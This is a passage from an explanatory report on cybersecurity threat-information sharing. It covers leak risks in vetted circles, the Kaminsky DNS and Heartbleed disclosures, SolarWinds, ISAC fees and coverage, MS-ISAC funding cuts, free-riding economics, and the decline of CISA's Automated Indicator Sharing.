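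The stolen InfraGard data were basic, and some entries lacked even an email address, but a criminal could still use them to choose whom to impersonate or deceive. The members included people responsible for protecting power, health and financial systems, and Dark Reading's *Stolen Data on 80K+ Members of FBI-Run InfraGard Reportedly for Sale* quoted a former member who considered the list valuable to adversaries for that reason. Running a vetted circle creates this risk because it requires a list of trusted readers, which publishing threat reports does not.

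The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) mistakenly gave unauthorised users access to the restricted section for intelligence reports on its Homeland Security Information Network. A DHS inquiry found that the unauthorised access took place between 15 March and 11 May 2023. It became public only in September 2025, after the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, obtained the inquiry's memo through a freedom-of-information request. According to *Sensitive Intel Exposed* (Alger, 2025), thousands of users could have read the reports. The memo recorded 1,525 unauthorised views of 439 reports, including 518 views by private-sector users. This exposure was far more limited than publication, and the readers had accounts on an official network. But foreign nationals were among those with access, and the department can't tell what any reader did with a report afterwards.

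Intruders broke into HSIN in 2026. Staff twice dismissed alarms as false, and the intruders went unnoticed for about three weeks before DHS declared a breach on 4 June, according to TechRadar's *Hackers breached DHS after alarms were twice ruled 'false positives'*. The intruders stole files containing login credentials. DHS confirmed the intrusion in July. teiss' *DHS investigating cyberattack on Homeland Security information sharing network* reported that nobody knew who the attackers were or whether they had taken documents.

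### The DNS flaw of 2008

Outsiders can sometimes work out a secret once they know it exists. In 2008 Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates website names into network addresses. An attacker could plant false answers in a DNS server and send its users to, say, a fake copy of Google. Kaminsky persuaded several makers of DNS software to release patches together on 8 July. He told only a small group of experts how the attack worked and planned to present it publicly at a conference on 6 August.

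Kaminsky also asked other researchers not to speculate in public, a request that LWN described as largely ignored. As with Meltdown and Spectre, outsiders could study the repairs. On 21 July Halvar Flake, a specialist in taking software apart, posted his guess about the flaw. *Kaminsky's DNS Issue Leaked* (natron, 2008) describes the guess as close but incomplete. Matasano, a security company that Kaminsky had briefed, then published a post that filled in the rest.

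Matasano took the post down quickly, but automatic news readers had already copied it. According to Linux Journal's *Details of DNS Glitch Slip into the Wild*, Matasano's founder, Thomas Ptacek, apologised and explained that the company had written the post in advance, to use once somebody else revealed the flaw, and had published it by accident. Ptacek had been among those who doubted that Kaminsky had found anything new, and Bitdefender's *On The Cost of 5 Minutes Of Fame* describes the briefing as Kaminsky's attempt to restore his credibility. Kaminsky had enlarged the circle to convince sceptics, and the leak came from the company of one he had convinced.

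By 23 July Metasploit, a free toolkit for testing whether systems can be broken into, included a working attack, and the SANS Internet Storm Center told readers that this made patching more urgent. Kaminsky had wanted 29 days between the patch and the details but got 13. Publishing all the details on 8 July would have been worse, since attackers could have had the same code two days later, when far fewer servers had the patch.

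### What the number of recipients does to the risk

If each recipient of a secret independently has a 0.1% chance of leaking it, the chance that at least one of *n* recipients leaks it is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| Recipients | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 700 | 50% |
| 4,000 | 98% |

MAPP has about 100 recipients, and about 4,000 people joined the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition. The risk of a leak recurs each time a group shares details. With 100 partners and 12 monthly releases, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be about 70%.

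In the invented case of 1,000 exposed defenders, a circle of 300 did better than silence only if the chance of an early leak stayed below about 22%, and better than publication if it stayed below about 76%. If each of the 300 members has a 0.1% chance of leaking early, the chance of at least one early leak is 26%, so the circle would do slightly worse than silence but much better than publication. Even a 0.1% chance per member could therefore make sharing a mistake for a company that would otherwise have said nothing.

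Recipients' risks of leaking are often correlated. At least 19 MAPP partners in 2025 were Chinese companies subject to the same law, so a single government decision could force all of them to hand over details. Treating their risks as independent could overstate the chance of at least one leak, because the leaks would depend on one political decision rather than 19 unrelated accidents. It could also badly understate that chance if the decision were likely, because a 0.1% risk per partner would then be far too low.

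The calculation also leaves out the circle's own systems. The intruder on the vendor-sec server could read everyone's messages without compromising any member, so halving the membership would not have made the server safer. A small circle with a poorly maintained server can be riskier than a larger one with competent administrators.

Some recipients are also more likely to leak than others. If 90 of the 100 never leaked and the other ten each had a 1% chance of leaking, the group's risk would still be about 10%, but removing those ten would eliminate it. Microsoft's tiers are based on this reasoning. However, it is hard to identify those ten before they leak. DPTech, for example, passed Microsoft's checks.

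The risk per recipient probably also rises with the size of the group. Members of a very large group may feel less responsible for a secret that thousands of others also hold, and a larger collection of secrets gives intruders more reason to break in. The table may therefore understate the risk of leaks from large circles.

### Why nobody can compute a leak rate

Nobody knows whether a leak rate of 0.1% is realistic, because neither the number of leaks nor the number of secrets that could have leaked is available. News reports cover the secrets that got out, but nobody counts the ones that members kept until the patch was ready, which might number in the tens of thousands.

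MAPP has had far fewer confirmed leaks than the table's rate of 0.1% would predict. Microsoft made about 200 monthly releases between August 2008 and July 2025. With 80 to 100 partners throughout, that makes 16,000 to 20,000 chances for a partner to leak, so we would expect 16 to 20 leaks. Microsoft has confirmed one and investigated at least two more. One leak in 18,000 chances would be a rate of about 0.006%.

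Both parts of that figure are unreliable. The programme's size varied (in 2021 it had 80 members, about ten of them in China, according to Gizmodo), and not every partner received every package. More importantly, the figure includes only the one leak that Microsoft both noticed and traced. DPTech's leak came to light because someone put the code on a public forum. A partner that handed the same file to an intelligence service would leave no such trace, and any later attacks would look the same as attacks by someone who had found the flaw independently.

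This also makes it easy to blame a leak for attacks that had another cause. In 2021 the attackers demonstrably knew of the flaws before Microsoft told its partners. If the attacks had started in late February instead of January, the case against the partners would have looked very strong but might still have been wrong.

A circle could trace more leaks by making small, harmless changes to each recipient's copy, so that a file found outside can be matched to the member who received it. Microsoft says it takes "known and confidential" steps against misuse, which may include something similar. But the marks help only when someone finds a leaked copy, so they would do little to reveal a government that reads a file and keeps it.

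### What a delay of a few days is worth

Defenders can fairly reply that a secret doesn't have to last to be useful. Perry Metzger made this point to a cryptography mailing list the morning after details of the DNS flaw leaked. He wasn't surprised, since he thought a secret known to more than one person never lasts long, but he added that "it was good that we had a couple extra weeks to patch" (Metzger, 2008, *Kaminsky finds DNS exploit*).

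Those weeks may have been worth more than the two Kaminsky lost. Suppose, with an invented rate, that administrators repair 5% of the remaining vulnerable servers every day. They would have repaired 49% after 13 days and 77% after the full 29. Less than half of the planned delay would give nearly two thirds of the planned benefit, because daily repairs are highest at the start, when the most servers are still vulnerable.

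The known leaks of flaws fit this argument fairly well. In 2003 the Kerberos and Sun flaws became public two or three days before the official announcements, and in 2012 the proof of concept appeared two days after the patch. In each case makers had already done much of their work in secret, so all three embargoes were partial successes compared with having no embargo.

The argument for delaying disclosure is much weaker when details leak unnoticed. A delay helps defenders only if attackers also have to wait for the details, and the intruder on the vendor-sec mailing list did not. During an embargo, users can't tell whether details have leaked this way, and usually the circle's organisers can't either.

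Keeping details secret for a few days may also help defenders less than it used to. Microsoft (2026) claims in its annual security report that AI has compressed the security cycle "from days to minutes". Microsoft sells security products, and the phrase covers both attack and defence. But if it is even roughly right for attackers who study patches, withholding an explanation after the patch is out, as Kaminsky did, gives defenders less time than it did in 2008. Notice before the patch then becomes more useful, because a filter that is ready when the patch appears doesn't depend on attackers being slow.

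## Which defenders are left outside

Organisers who worry about leaks keep their sharing groups small and vet newcomers carefully. Those precautions also exclude honest defenders, many of them small organisations that attackers can break into easily. Even a group that welcomes small organisations may charge more than they can afford, or send alerts their staff have no time to read.

### Fees, staff, rules and trust

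Most ISACs charge by size, so the lowest fees look modest. WaterISAC, the American centre for drinking water and wastewater utilities, charges utilities serving 3,300 people or fewer $125 a year in 2026, according to its *Membership* page. The largest combined utilities pay $11,800. Health-ISAC charges $2,400 to any health organisation with revenue below $100 million and has special rates for non-profits and medical schools. The Australian centre CI-ISAC charges its smallest members $1,500 in 2026 and plans to charge them $2,500 in 2027.

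These fees still take the largest share of revenue from the smallest members. A dental practice with revenue of $1 million would pay Health-ISAC 0.24% of it. A company with revenue of $12 billion would pay $30,000, a share about one-thousandth as large.

FS-ISAC also gives its smaller members less. It divides members into nine tiers, mainly by assets or revenue. The lowest tier gets one login to the alert system, and the highest gets unlimited logins. The bottom three tiers don't get the fortnightly regional threat calls. The bottom two can't get automated feeds, and the next three have to pay extra for them. A bank with one IT employee therefore receives alerts that a person has to read, but not the feed its security tools could act on directly.

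Lack of staff is probably a bigger obstacle than fees for small water utilities, since many have not joined even at a price of $125. Security analyst Wendy Nather coined the term "security poverty line" for organisations that can't afford effective security, usually because they lack money for IT. Her *The Security Poverty Line, and junk food* (2011) describes an organisation whose only IT employee is too busy fixing faults and installing new systems to look after the old ones. Such an organisation rents or borrows expertise, runs everything on old hardware and leaves decisions about risk to its suppliers.

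Nather also looked at what $2,000 would buy, which was mostly older preventive technology, such as antivirus programs and a scanner that lists weaknesses the buyer can't afford to repair. Similarly, a small organisation that receives an ISAC alert may learn of a danger but still have to find somebody who can deal with it. Jisc, which supports computing in British universities, summarised a later talk in which Nather argued that most security guidance suits organisations above the line.

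Eligibility rules exclude some defenders. WaterISAC accepts people whose jobs include management, security or emergency response at a utility, a relevant public authority, a trade association or a firm that utilities hire for certain kinds of work. They must also be based in the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the United Kingdom or the Netherlands. A Mexican utility may use the same pumps and control software as a Texan one, but it can't join. FS-ISAC admits institutions from around the world but reserves its two lowest tiers for North America, so a small credit union in Ireland can't join at those tiers as an American one can.

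Limits by country have a defensible purpose. Microsoft gives less notice to partners whose governments can demand details of flaws, and a water centre might reasonably worry about such demands too. But a list of countries also excludes utilities in places that pose no such risk.

Earning members' trust is harder than paying a membership fee. Some groups require existing members to nominate or vouch for newcomers, and the only IT manager at a rural hospital may not know any members. People in security often earn trust by helping with an incident, but outsiders rarely hear about the incidents they could help with. Nobody seems to have counted how many suitable people this keeps out.

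### Members and the organisations at risk

The United States has nearly 50,000 community drinking water systems and more than 16,000 wastewater treatment works. In a letter to Congress, five water organisations, including AMWA, the association of large public water utilities, put WaterISAC's membership at 640 systems, or about 1% of the total (AMWA 2025). A year later, AMWA's *Invest in Water, Invest in America* (2026) still described "only several hundred" systems as having full access. AMWA was asking Congress to subsidise membership, so it had a reason to stress how few had joined, but WaterISAC's own figures are similar.

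Coverage looks much better when measured by population. WaterISAC (2024) announced that it had passed 600 members, more than 70% of them utilities, and that together they served about 231 million people, nearly 70% of the population. In 2004, the transit ISAC similarly covered few agencies but most passengers.

The water utilities outside WaterISAC are mostly small. About 91% of community drinking water systems serve 10,000 people or fewer. Senator Markey's office (2023) reported that roughly half of the larger utilities had joined WaterISAC, but less than 0.1% of the smaller ones had. If "smaller" means those 91%, fewer than 50 small systems belonged. The number has probably risen since, because WaterISAC began recruiting with the National Rural Water Association. They now offer a free year of WaterISAC membership to the association's utilities that serve fewer than 10,000 people and apply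 by the end of 2026.

It's less clear how much these utilities miss. AMWA and its partners illustrated WaterISAC's value with a case from January 2025, when it told members about attacks on four flaws in Ivanti software within 24 hours of an advisory from CISA and the FBI. A non-member who read that advisory would have known sooner. WaterISAC picked out the warning for people who don't read every government advisory, which is useful but doesn't require limiting membership to vetted defenders.

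Many utilities also have problems that no confidential report would solve. In *Testimony of Lindsey Rechtin* (2026), the head of a Kentucky water district cited 2024 research on industrial control systems exposed to the internet. The research found that anyone could operate more than half of those belonging to water and wastewater utilities without logging in. These utilities need somebody to set a password and take the devices off the internet.

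Finance has done much better. FS-ISAC had 7,000 members in 2017, when there were roughly 11,000 American banks and credit unions. Its members also included insurers, investment firms and foreign institutions, so it covered a smaller share of American banks than that ratio suggests, but the share must have been far above 1%. Banks have money, regulators who ask about security, and a long history of losing money to criminals who then target other banks.

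### The Multi-State ISAC loses its federal funding

The Multi-State ISAC used to be free but has started to charge. It serves state, local, tribal and territorial governments in the United States, including school districts, libraries, public hospitals and police departments. The non-profit Center for Internet Security runs it. According to Route Fifty's *‘It’s not over’* (2026), it began to receive federal money in 2005.

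In March 2025 CISA cut $10 million, about half of the MS-ISAC's budget, according to the National Association of Counties' *Cybersecurity group retools after funding cut* (2026). The rest of the federal money ended that September, when CISA let its agreement with the Center for Internet Security expire. The government cited overlap with other federal programmes and a change in priorities, according to Government Technology's *Texas Purchases Statewide MS-ISAC Membership Under New Model*. The MS-ISAC then moved to paid membership.

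Cybersecurity Dive's *MS-ISAC enters uncertain new era after losing federal funding* (2026) gives the membership before and after:

| | When federal funding ended | Mid-June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All members | 18,574 | 5,618 |
| States and territories | 56 | 23 |
| Local bodies with their own membership | Not given separately | About 2,700 |
| Local bodies covered by their state's membership | None | 2,895 |

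The centre had lost about 70% of its members in under nine months. Local governments that left no longer received ransomware alerts, indicators from other members' intrusions or advice on defending against them. They also lost access to the centre's staff, including its round-the-clock security operations centre and help with incident response, and to a service that blocks known malicious domains. For a town with no security staff, the blocking service may be the greatest loss, because it works without anyone having to read alerts or advice. Cybersecurity Dive adds that former members may struggle to get affordable insurance, since insurers consider ISAC membership.

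Washington State left because of a budget deficit, and nearly 500 local bodies there lost what a state official called "a shared operating picture". Kentucky left after reviewing its own security programmes and deciding that membership was not worth the price. Not every government that left was undefended, and CISA says it still gives state and local governments free tools and threat information.

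The 18,574 figure also overstates how many governments relied on the centre. Joining had been free, and when the centre began removing organisations that had neither paid nor cancelled, it started with those that used few of its services. The centre still collects data from about 400,000 computers and other devices and nearly 1,100 intrusion sensors, only slightly fewer than before, so most of the members that left probably supplied little of the data.

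Even free membership leaves many local bodies out. By November 2026, according to NACo, 16 states were paying for everyone within their borders. According to Center for Internet Security's *Standing Strong Together*, more than 25,000 local bodies are eligible through such deals. The Texas deal alone covers more than 6,000 state and local bodies. But in June, 2,895 bodies across all the participating states were members through these deals, about one in nine of those eligible. The two figures may come from different months, but that would explain little of the gap. Some officials may not know that their state has paid, and others may have no time for another source of alerts.

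Subsidies for the smallest governments are limited. In June the centre had 1,592 members with annual budgets below $25 million, and 254 of them (16%) received a discount or free membership. The Center for Internet Security announced in *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services* that governments could spend federal cybersecurity grants on the fees. But that grant programme expired in September 2025, and Congress had not renewed it when the association of state chief information officers wrote to ask for its return, according to SC Media's *NASCIO urges Congress to reauthorize grant program and address AI governance*. Senator Mark Warner has drafted a bill that would give the centre $50 million a year to make its services free again, according to MeriTalk's *Warner Bill Would Restore Funding for MS-ISAC Cyber Program*. The proposed funding is about two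 and a half times the centre's old budget.

### Who heard about Heartbleed early

Large companies can be left out of a circle too, as several were in April 2014 with Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL. OpenSSL is free software that encrypts traffic for much of the web. One of its features lets a computer check that a connection is still open by sending the server a short text and its length, and asking for the text back. The server didn't check the length, so an attacker could send one letter, claim to have sent 64,000, and receive whatever was next to it in the server's memory. That might include passwords or the private key a website uses to prove its identity, and the theft normally left no trace in the server's logs.

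Neel Mehta of Google found the flaw by 21 March, and Google began repairing its own servers. CloudFlare, which carries traffic for many websites, heard about it around the end of the month. Google told OpenSSL's developers on 1 April. Akamai, a competitor of CloudFlare, had repaired its systems by 4 April. Facebook said that it also had protections in place before OpenSSL published the flaw and a fix on 7 April.

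Amazon Web Services, Yahoo, Twitter, Cisco and the developers of Ubuntu Linux were among those that had no early notice of the Heartbleed bug. Red Hat, whose packages many servers use, heard only shortly before the public did. The US government said it learned of the bug from the public announcement. On 8 April researchers showed that they could collect Yahoo users' passwords. The Canada Revenue Agency closed its online tax services that day, but by then someone had taken about 900 people's social insurance numbers.

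Supporters of the selection can point out that a leak would have been very damaging, because anyone who learned of the flaw could have exploited it within hours. It therefore made sense to start with companies that could each protect many websites at once. Mark Cox of OpenSSL explained that the developers had planned to publish on 9 April, which would have left time to prepare others. Then a Finnish company, Codenomicon, found the same flaw independently. Because the two discoveries came so close together, the developers feared that others would follow, and they published the day they heard about the second.

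The main objection is that nobody applied a published rule for deciding whom to tell. Google had told some infrastructure providers, but Cox said OpenSSL didn't know which ones. CloudFlare and Akamai got a head start over competitors for reasons the competitors couldn't examine. If the aim was to protect as many users as possible, Yahoo and Amazon had as strong a claim to early notice as CloudFlare. The Linux companies had an even stronger claim, because most administrators wait for them to package a fix before installing it.

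On balance, the early repairs were worth making, but the list of organisations told early was badly chosen. Publishing on 21 March without a packaged fix would have exposed everyone, including the customers of CloudFlare and Akamai. But if the main Linux companies had been given a few days' notice, under the kind of embargo CERTs routinely run, far more servers could have received the fix on the day of the announcement. That notice might also have leaked, and the second discovery shows that time was short.

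### When a provider can protect a non-member

Website owners who used CloudFlare had no reason to mind being outside the circle that learned early about Heartbleed, the 2014 bug in OpenSSL. CloudFlare fixed its own servers, which protected visitors' encrypted connections to its customers' sites before most of those customers knew about the bug. The best reply to the complaint that vetted circles abandon small defenders is that their suppliers can protect them. A dentist, for example, doesn't need to attend threat calls if the dentist's software maker, email host and security company do.

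ISACs can help organisations outside their membership through the companies that serve them. FS-ISAC admits companies that manage security for others, and it has a direct channel to large suppliers such as Akamai and Google Cloud for use during an incident. WaterISAC admits engineering firms that work for utilities. An AMBER label lets a provider pass a report to clients who need it. Often the provider can protect its clients without telling them anything, by blocking an address in a filter it runs for all of them. Such protection is probably better than membership for organisations below Nather's security poverty line.

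The effect can be large. In the invented example of 1,000 exposed defenders, sharing within a circle of 300 protected 180 members, and publication protected those 180 plus 100 of the 700 outsiders. Suppose 400 of the outsiders rely on a provider that is inside the circle and can stop the attack centrally.

| | Provider can fix it centrally | Each victim must act for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the circle | 580 protected | 180 protected |
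| Publish | About 623 protected | 280 protected |
| Circle's share of the benefit of publishing | 93% | 64% |

In the first column, publication still protects more defenders, because the provider reads public reports too and about 43 of the other 300 outsiders would act on their own. But the difference is small enough that even a modest risk of helping attackers would justify secrecy.

The figures in the second column are worse because some work can't be done from outside. A provider can repair software it hosts, send an automatic update or change a filter. It usually can't tell whether an intruder got into a client's own machines last month, unless the client also pays it to keep and search the records. It also can't change passwords that staff have reused elsewhere.

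Repairing a server vulnerable to Heartbleed stopped further theft, but an attacker who had already copied the website's private key could go on impersonating the site until its owner replaced both the key and its certificate. Zakir Durumeric and his colleagues found that only about a tenth of the vulnerable sites replaced their certificates in the month after the bug was announced. Some of those kept the old key, so an attacker who had copied it could still impersonate them.

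Providers also miss some small organisations. Some of these run old software on their own hardware and have no security company. Others depend on a local IT firm that is outside the sharing groups too.

### Why SolarWinds customers needed the details

The SolarWinds case of December 2020 belongs in the second column. SolarWinds made Orion, a program that organisations use to manage their networks. Intruders, whom the US government later identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, hid code in Orion updates distributed between March and June. Fewer than 18,000 customers installed one. The code stayed inactive for up to two weeks, then contacted a domain that the intruders controlled. The intruders chose a much smaller number of victims to pursue further.

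Orion ran on the customers' own servers. A clean update could remove the hidden code, but it couldn't show what the intruders had done or whether they had created another way back in, so each customer had to search its own records.

The security company FireEye had discovered the operation while investigating a breach of its own network. On 13 December it published a description of the code, the domain it contacted, fingerprints of the altered files and free rules that security tools could use to detect them. Anyone with the right records could check whether a server had contacted that domain. CISA ordered federal agencies to disconnect Orion the same day. Other researchers soon found that the code's messages to the domain contained encoded names of victims' networks, and they published tools to decode them. Outsiders could then help identify victims that FireEye didn't know about.

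Publication warned the intruders, who could erase their traces or rely on access they had gained elsewhere. FireEye had already announced on 8 December that somebody had broken into its systems, so the intruders probably expected trouble. Publication gave other criminals little help, because the hidden code took orders only through servers that the intruders controlled. With Heartbleed, by contrast, a description of the flaw was nearly enough to exploit it. Details that help victims to search are often safer to publish than details that explain how to break in.

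A vetted group would have been a poor way to warn Orion's customers, who included government departments, technology companies and universities in many countries. No ISAC covered them all. SolarWinds could have warned them privately, and it did write to about 33,000 customers. But a warning sent to that many organisations is unlikely to stay secret for a day, so trying to keep it secret would have achieved almost nothing. The White House later counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies among the victims that the intruders had pursued further.

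This is strong evidence for publishing detection details, though not for every defender. An organisation that buys Orion has a network complicated enough to need it and usually has staff to run it. A town or a clinic below the poverty line may keep no records of which domains its computers contact, and nobody there would know how to search them, so it could not use the details even if they were published.

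Some American states now provide people to help defend local organisations. Help Net Security's *US states step up cyber defenses to protect local communities* (2026) describes university clinics in which students help local organisations for free, regional centres that detect and respond to intrusions, and volunteer corps that states can send after an attack. Unlike a distant software maker or an alert, these teams can search a small organisation's systems. The programmes struggle with funding, staffing and keeping people involved long term.

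## Why members stop contributing

Members of a vetted group can read what others send without contributing anything themselves. If every member does this, the group has nothing to share, however carefully it vets people and protects their secrets. Economists have worked out when a rational company would withhold information. The US government's own system for exchanging indicators lost two thirds of its participants in four years.

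### Two banks with one report each

Suppose two banks have each had a break-in, and each could write a report for the other. In invented units, a report places a burden of 10 on the bank that writes it, counting staff time, legal review and the risk of embarrassment, and gives a benefit of 30 to the bank that reads it.

| | Bank B shares | Bank B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Bank A shares | Both gain 20 | A loses 10, B gains 30 |
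| Bank A stays silent | A gains 30, B loses 10 | Neither gains anything |

Whatever bank B does, bank A is better off by 10 if it stays silent, and the same is true for bank B. So both try to free ride and end up with nothing, when each could have had 20 if both had shared.

Banks have more to lose by staying silent if they expect to deal with each other again. If bank A's silence ends the exchange for good, it gains 10 once and loses 20 in every later round. Sharing is then worthwhile as long as the chance of another round is at least one in three, which is the cost of a report divided by its value to the reader.

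### Two economic models that disagree

Companies can fail to share even when reports cost nothing to write, as Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, showed with a model of two companies. Each protects one set of data, such as its customer records. Spending more makes a breach less likely, though each extra dollar helps less than the one before. Each company also benefits from whatever part of its security knowledge the other shares. Company 1 chooses its own spending, x₁, to make this total as small as possible:

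P(x₁, θ₂x₂) · L₁ + x₁

Here P is the probability of a breach at company 1 and L₁ is the loss a breach would cause. The other company spends x₂ and shares a fraction θ₂ of what it learns.

In the simplest model, a dollar's worth of shared knowledge protects a company as well as a dollar of its own spending. Suppose two companies would each spend $100,000 on security without sharing, and an agreement obliges each to share half of what it learns. Both cut their spending to about $66,700. With half of the other's spending added, each has the same protection as before for two thirds of the money.

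If company 1 stops sharing while company 2 continues, company 2 has to pay for all of its own protection again, so its spending returns to $100,000. Company 1 still receives half of the resulting knowledge, so it now needs to spend only $50,000. Company 1 saves about $16,700 by not sharing, because company 2 has to spend more.

Company 2 has the same temptation, and when neither company shares, each spends $100,000. Gordon and colleagues conclude that companies left to choose for themselves will share nothing. In this model, a company whose partner shares nothing has no reason to prefer either choice, since sharing is free and brings nothing back. But even a tiny cost of writing a report would give it a reason not to share.

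The free-riding result depends on the assumption that shared knowledge makes a company's own security spending less worthwhile. The opposite case, which the paper calls unrealistic, seems quite realistic for an alert about a newly discovered flaw, because the alert does nothing for a company until it pays somebody to repair the flaw. If shared knowledge prompts the recipient to spend more, the recipient also has more to share in return, and the same mathematics then favours sharing. The result therefore fits general knowledge about defence better than urgent warnings.

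Gordon and colleagues also found that sharing can leave a company slightly less secure. In one of their numerical examples, the company cuts its spending from 1.70 to 1.56 units and its chance of a breach rises from 0.185% to 0.194%. The company is still better off, because the savings outweigh the extra expected loss. Counting only break-ins would therefore make this sharing group look like a failure.

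If somebody could enforce sharing at no cost, both companies would gain. Gordon and colleagues propose that a sharing centre charge each member for the losses the other members actually suffer, minus the losses they would expect if everyone behaved well. Each member would then care about the others' losses as much as its own, and the payments would average out to zero. But the centre would need to know every member's losses and chance of a breach, and a bank that won't tell an ISAC about a break-in is unlikely to let it audit the damage. Gordon and colleagues also suggest subsidies that depend on how much a member shares, subsidised insurance, and regulation.

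Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, reached a much more optimistic result by including customers in their model. Two competitors choose how much to invest in security and how much to share, and then set their prices. Customers trust a company more when they know that a competitor is sharing security information with it. But a company that reveals its breaches risks a leak that frightens away its own customers.

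Under these conditions each company shares some information but not all of it. This follows almost directly from the assumption that the first bit of sharing earns a company more than it loses from the risk of a leak, and the last bit earns it less. Sharing and investment also reinforce each other. When one company does more of either, its competitor responds by doing more of both.

Gal-Or and Ghose also found that larger companies share more, and that companies share more in industries where customers can easily switch. This is because sharing makes a competitor's product more attractive, so the competitor raises its price, which lets the company that shared raise its own. Customers therefore pay for some of the companies' gain, although society still does better than it would without sharing. Gal-Or and Ghose want the law to let members coordinate what they share but stop them from fixing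 prices.

In their model, free riding returns when the cost of security grows with sales. Sharing then lowers a competitor's cost of serving each customer, which lets the competitor cut its prices. No firm would share if sharing put customers off instead of reassuring them.

Which model fits an ISAC depends mainly on whether customers notice if a company shares information. Gal-Or and Ghose's example is a group of technology companies selling security products to large corporations, whose buyers might well ask about sharing. Few people choose a bank by what it tells FS-ISAC, and most households can't choose their water utility. For most ISACs, the more pessimistic model is probably closer to the truth, apart from its assumption that the companies deal with each other only once.

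Neither model has been tested against what members of a sharing group did. Gordon and colleagues cite a 2002 survey in which about 48% of respondents said their company notified nobody after a security incident, and fewer than 10% said it notified an ISAC. Free riding could explain those answers, but so could embarrassment or the lack of an ISAC in many industries at the time.

### Measuring what a member contributes

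A sharing group that wants to reward contributors or exclude free riders has to measure contributions, and the easiest way is to count them. *Beyond Free Riding* (Al-Ibrahim, Mohaisen and colleagues, 2017) argues that counting encourages a subtler kind of free riding, in which members send large amounts of raw, unchecked data because cleaning it costs money.

Suppose member A sends 10,000 entries from its firewall logs, 20 of them new and correct, and member B sends 40 indicators, 30 of them new and correct. A contributed 250 times as much by volume, but B supplied more that other members could use, and A left them with 9,980 entries to sift out.

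Al-Ibrahim and colleagues would score each indicator on four qualities:

- correctness, meaning whether its description matches a trusted reference
- relevance to the other members
- utility, meaning how much its details help to recognise an attack
- uniqueness, meaning how far it differs from what members have already seen

A member's score is a weighted average across everything it sends. In a test on the labels that antivirus products gave to malicious programs on VirusTotal, this score reportedly could pick out poor contributions that would have earned credit under a simple count.

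The trusted reference is a weakness because it contains only what somebody already knows. When an indicator is missing from the reference, the method predicts its label from similar ones, so it works worst on an attack unlike any before. The COVID-19 coalition had the same problem when it checked volunteers' reports against VirusTotal and threw out most of what was new. A score also does little for a member who spends an hour on a call explaining how an intruder got in, because the explanation contains no indicators, even though it may be the most valuable contribution of the month.

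### The decline of Automated Indicator Sharing

The US government tried to make contributing almost effortless with Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), which the Department of Homeland Security launched in 2016 and CISA now runs. Participants' computers send in indicators and defensive measures, such as rules for blocking an attack, and AIS passes them on in real time without naming the source. Joining is free and voluntary, and companies only have to sign terms of use, so vetting is much lighter than at most ISACs.

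The department's inspector general, an internal watchdog, gave the figures in DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025):

| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 30 | 74 | Not given |
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 4.6 million |
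| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10.3 million |

DHS OIG (2020) found that AIS was still gaining participants and volume, but that CISA had made limited progress on the quality of the information. DHS OIG (2022) repeated the criticism. Defense One (2022) reported that most indicators lacked the context people needed to act on them. The inspectors attributed this to limited functions, too few staff and outside factors.

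The next review, in September 2024, found that total participation had fallen from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, its lowest since 2017, according to The Record, and that the number of indicators had fallen by 93%. FedScoop's *CISA's outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* reported that CISA partly blamed a federal partner that had stopped sharing over security concerns. The inspectors also faulted CISA for having no strategy to recruit and keep participants.

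Those explanations account for different parts of the decline. The federal partner had supplied about 9 million indicators, so its departure explains almost all of the 9.1 million drop between 2021 and 2022. It can't explain why more than 150 participants had disappeared the year before. Poor quality is a plausible reason, since a company gains little from a feed it can't use, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

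The recovery in 2024 was just as fragile because it depended on one security company, which joined that March and supplied 89% of the indicators in the collection open to all participants and 83% of those in the federal collection. Without it, the total would have been about 1.5 million, roughly an eighth of the 2020 peak. The 10.3 million total also probably overstates what participants received, because DHS OIG adds the collections together and the company put more than 4 million indicators into each. If these were largely the same indicators, the number of different ones was closer to 5 million.

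Federal agencies gave CISA a range of reasons for not contributing, so it would be too simple to call them all free riders. Some would share only with other agencies. Some didn't want to spend staff time preparing their knowledge for outsiders, as in the example of the two banks. Others said they lacked the skill to produce anything the rest would value, and a penalty for silence would not have helped them.

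Recipients told CISA that they could cope with the volume of indicators but struggled to pick out the ones that mattered to their industry. Some had security devices with limited storage and preferred smaller collections made for their sector. CISA now scores each indicator so that participants can filter them. An industry ISAC has an advantage here because its members already belong to the same industry.

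The Departments of Commerce and Defense received indicators from AIS in 2021 and 2022 but didn't count them, according to MeriTalk, so they could hardly have told contributors whether the indicators were useful. For the 2025 review, DHS OIG surveyed 135 participants and got ten replies, all from private companies. The ten found AIS useful, but participants who ignore the feed would probably have ignored the survey too.

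AIS costs about $1 million a month to run, or about $114,000 a year for each of its 105 participants in 2024. That is close to the price of the cheapest market-leading commercial feeds, but it somewhat overstates the cost per recipient because some agencies receive AIS data indirectly and aren't counted. CISA told DHS OIG that it had no near-term plans to close AIS and would finish weighing the costs and benefits by June 2026. It also plans to fold AIS into a broader platform that focuses on particular groups and on two-way exchange.

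In 2023, CISA shared 2,315 classified indicators with a small number of companies that run critical infrastructure. It closed this more exclusive channel that December, having decided that classified indicators cost more in technology and staff than any assumed successes justified. Neither the open exchange nor the very closed one did well, and secrecy added to the cost of the closed one.

### The legal shield and its two lapses

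Reporting an incident also carries legal risks. A company that describes its own break-in may be giving evidence to regulators or to customers who want to sue it, and competitors who share information risk breaking antitrust law. The 2015 sharing law reduces these risks. Companies that share threat information under it get protection from liability and antitrust claims, and an exemption from disclosure rules, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026).

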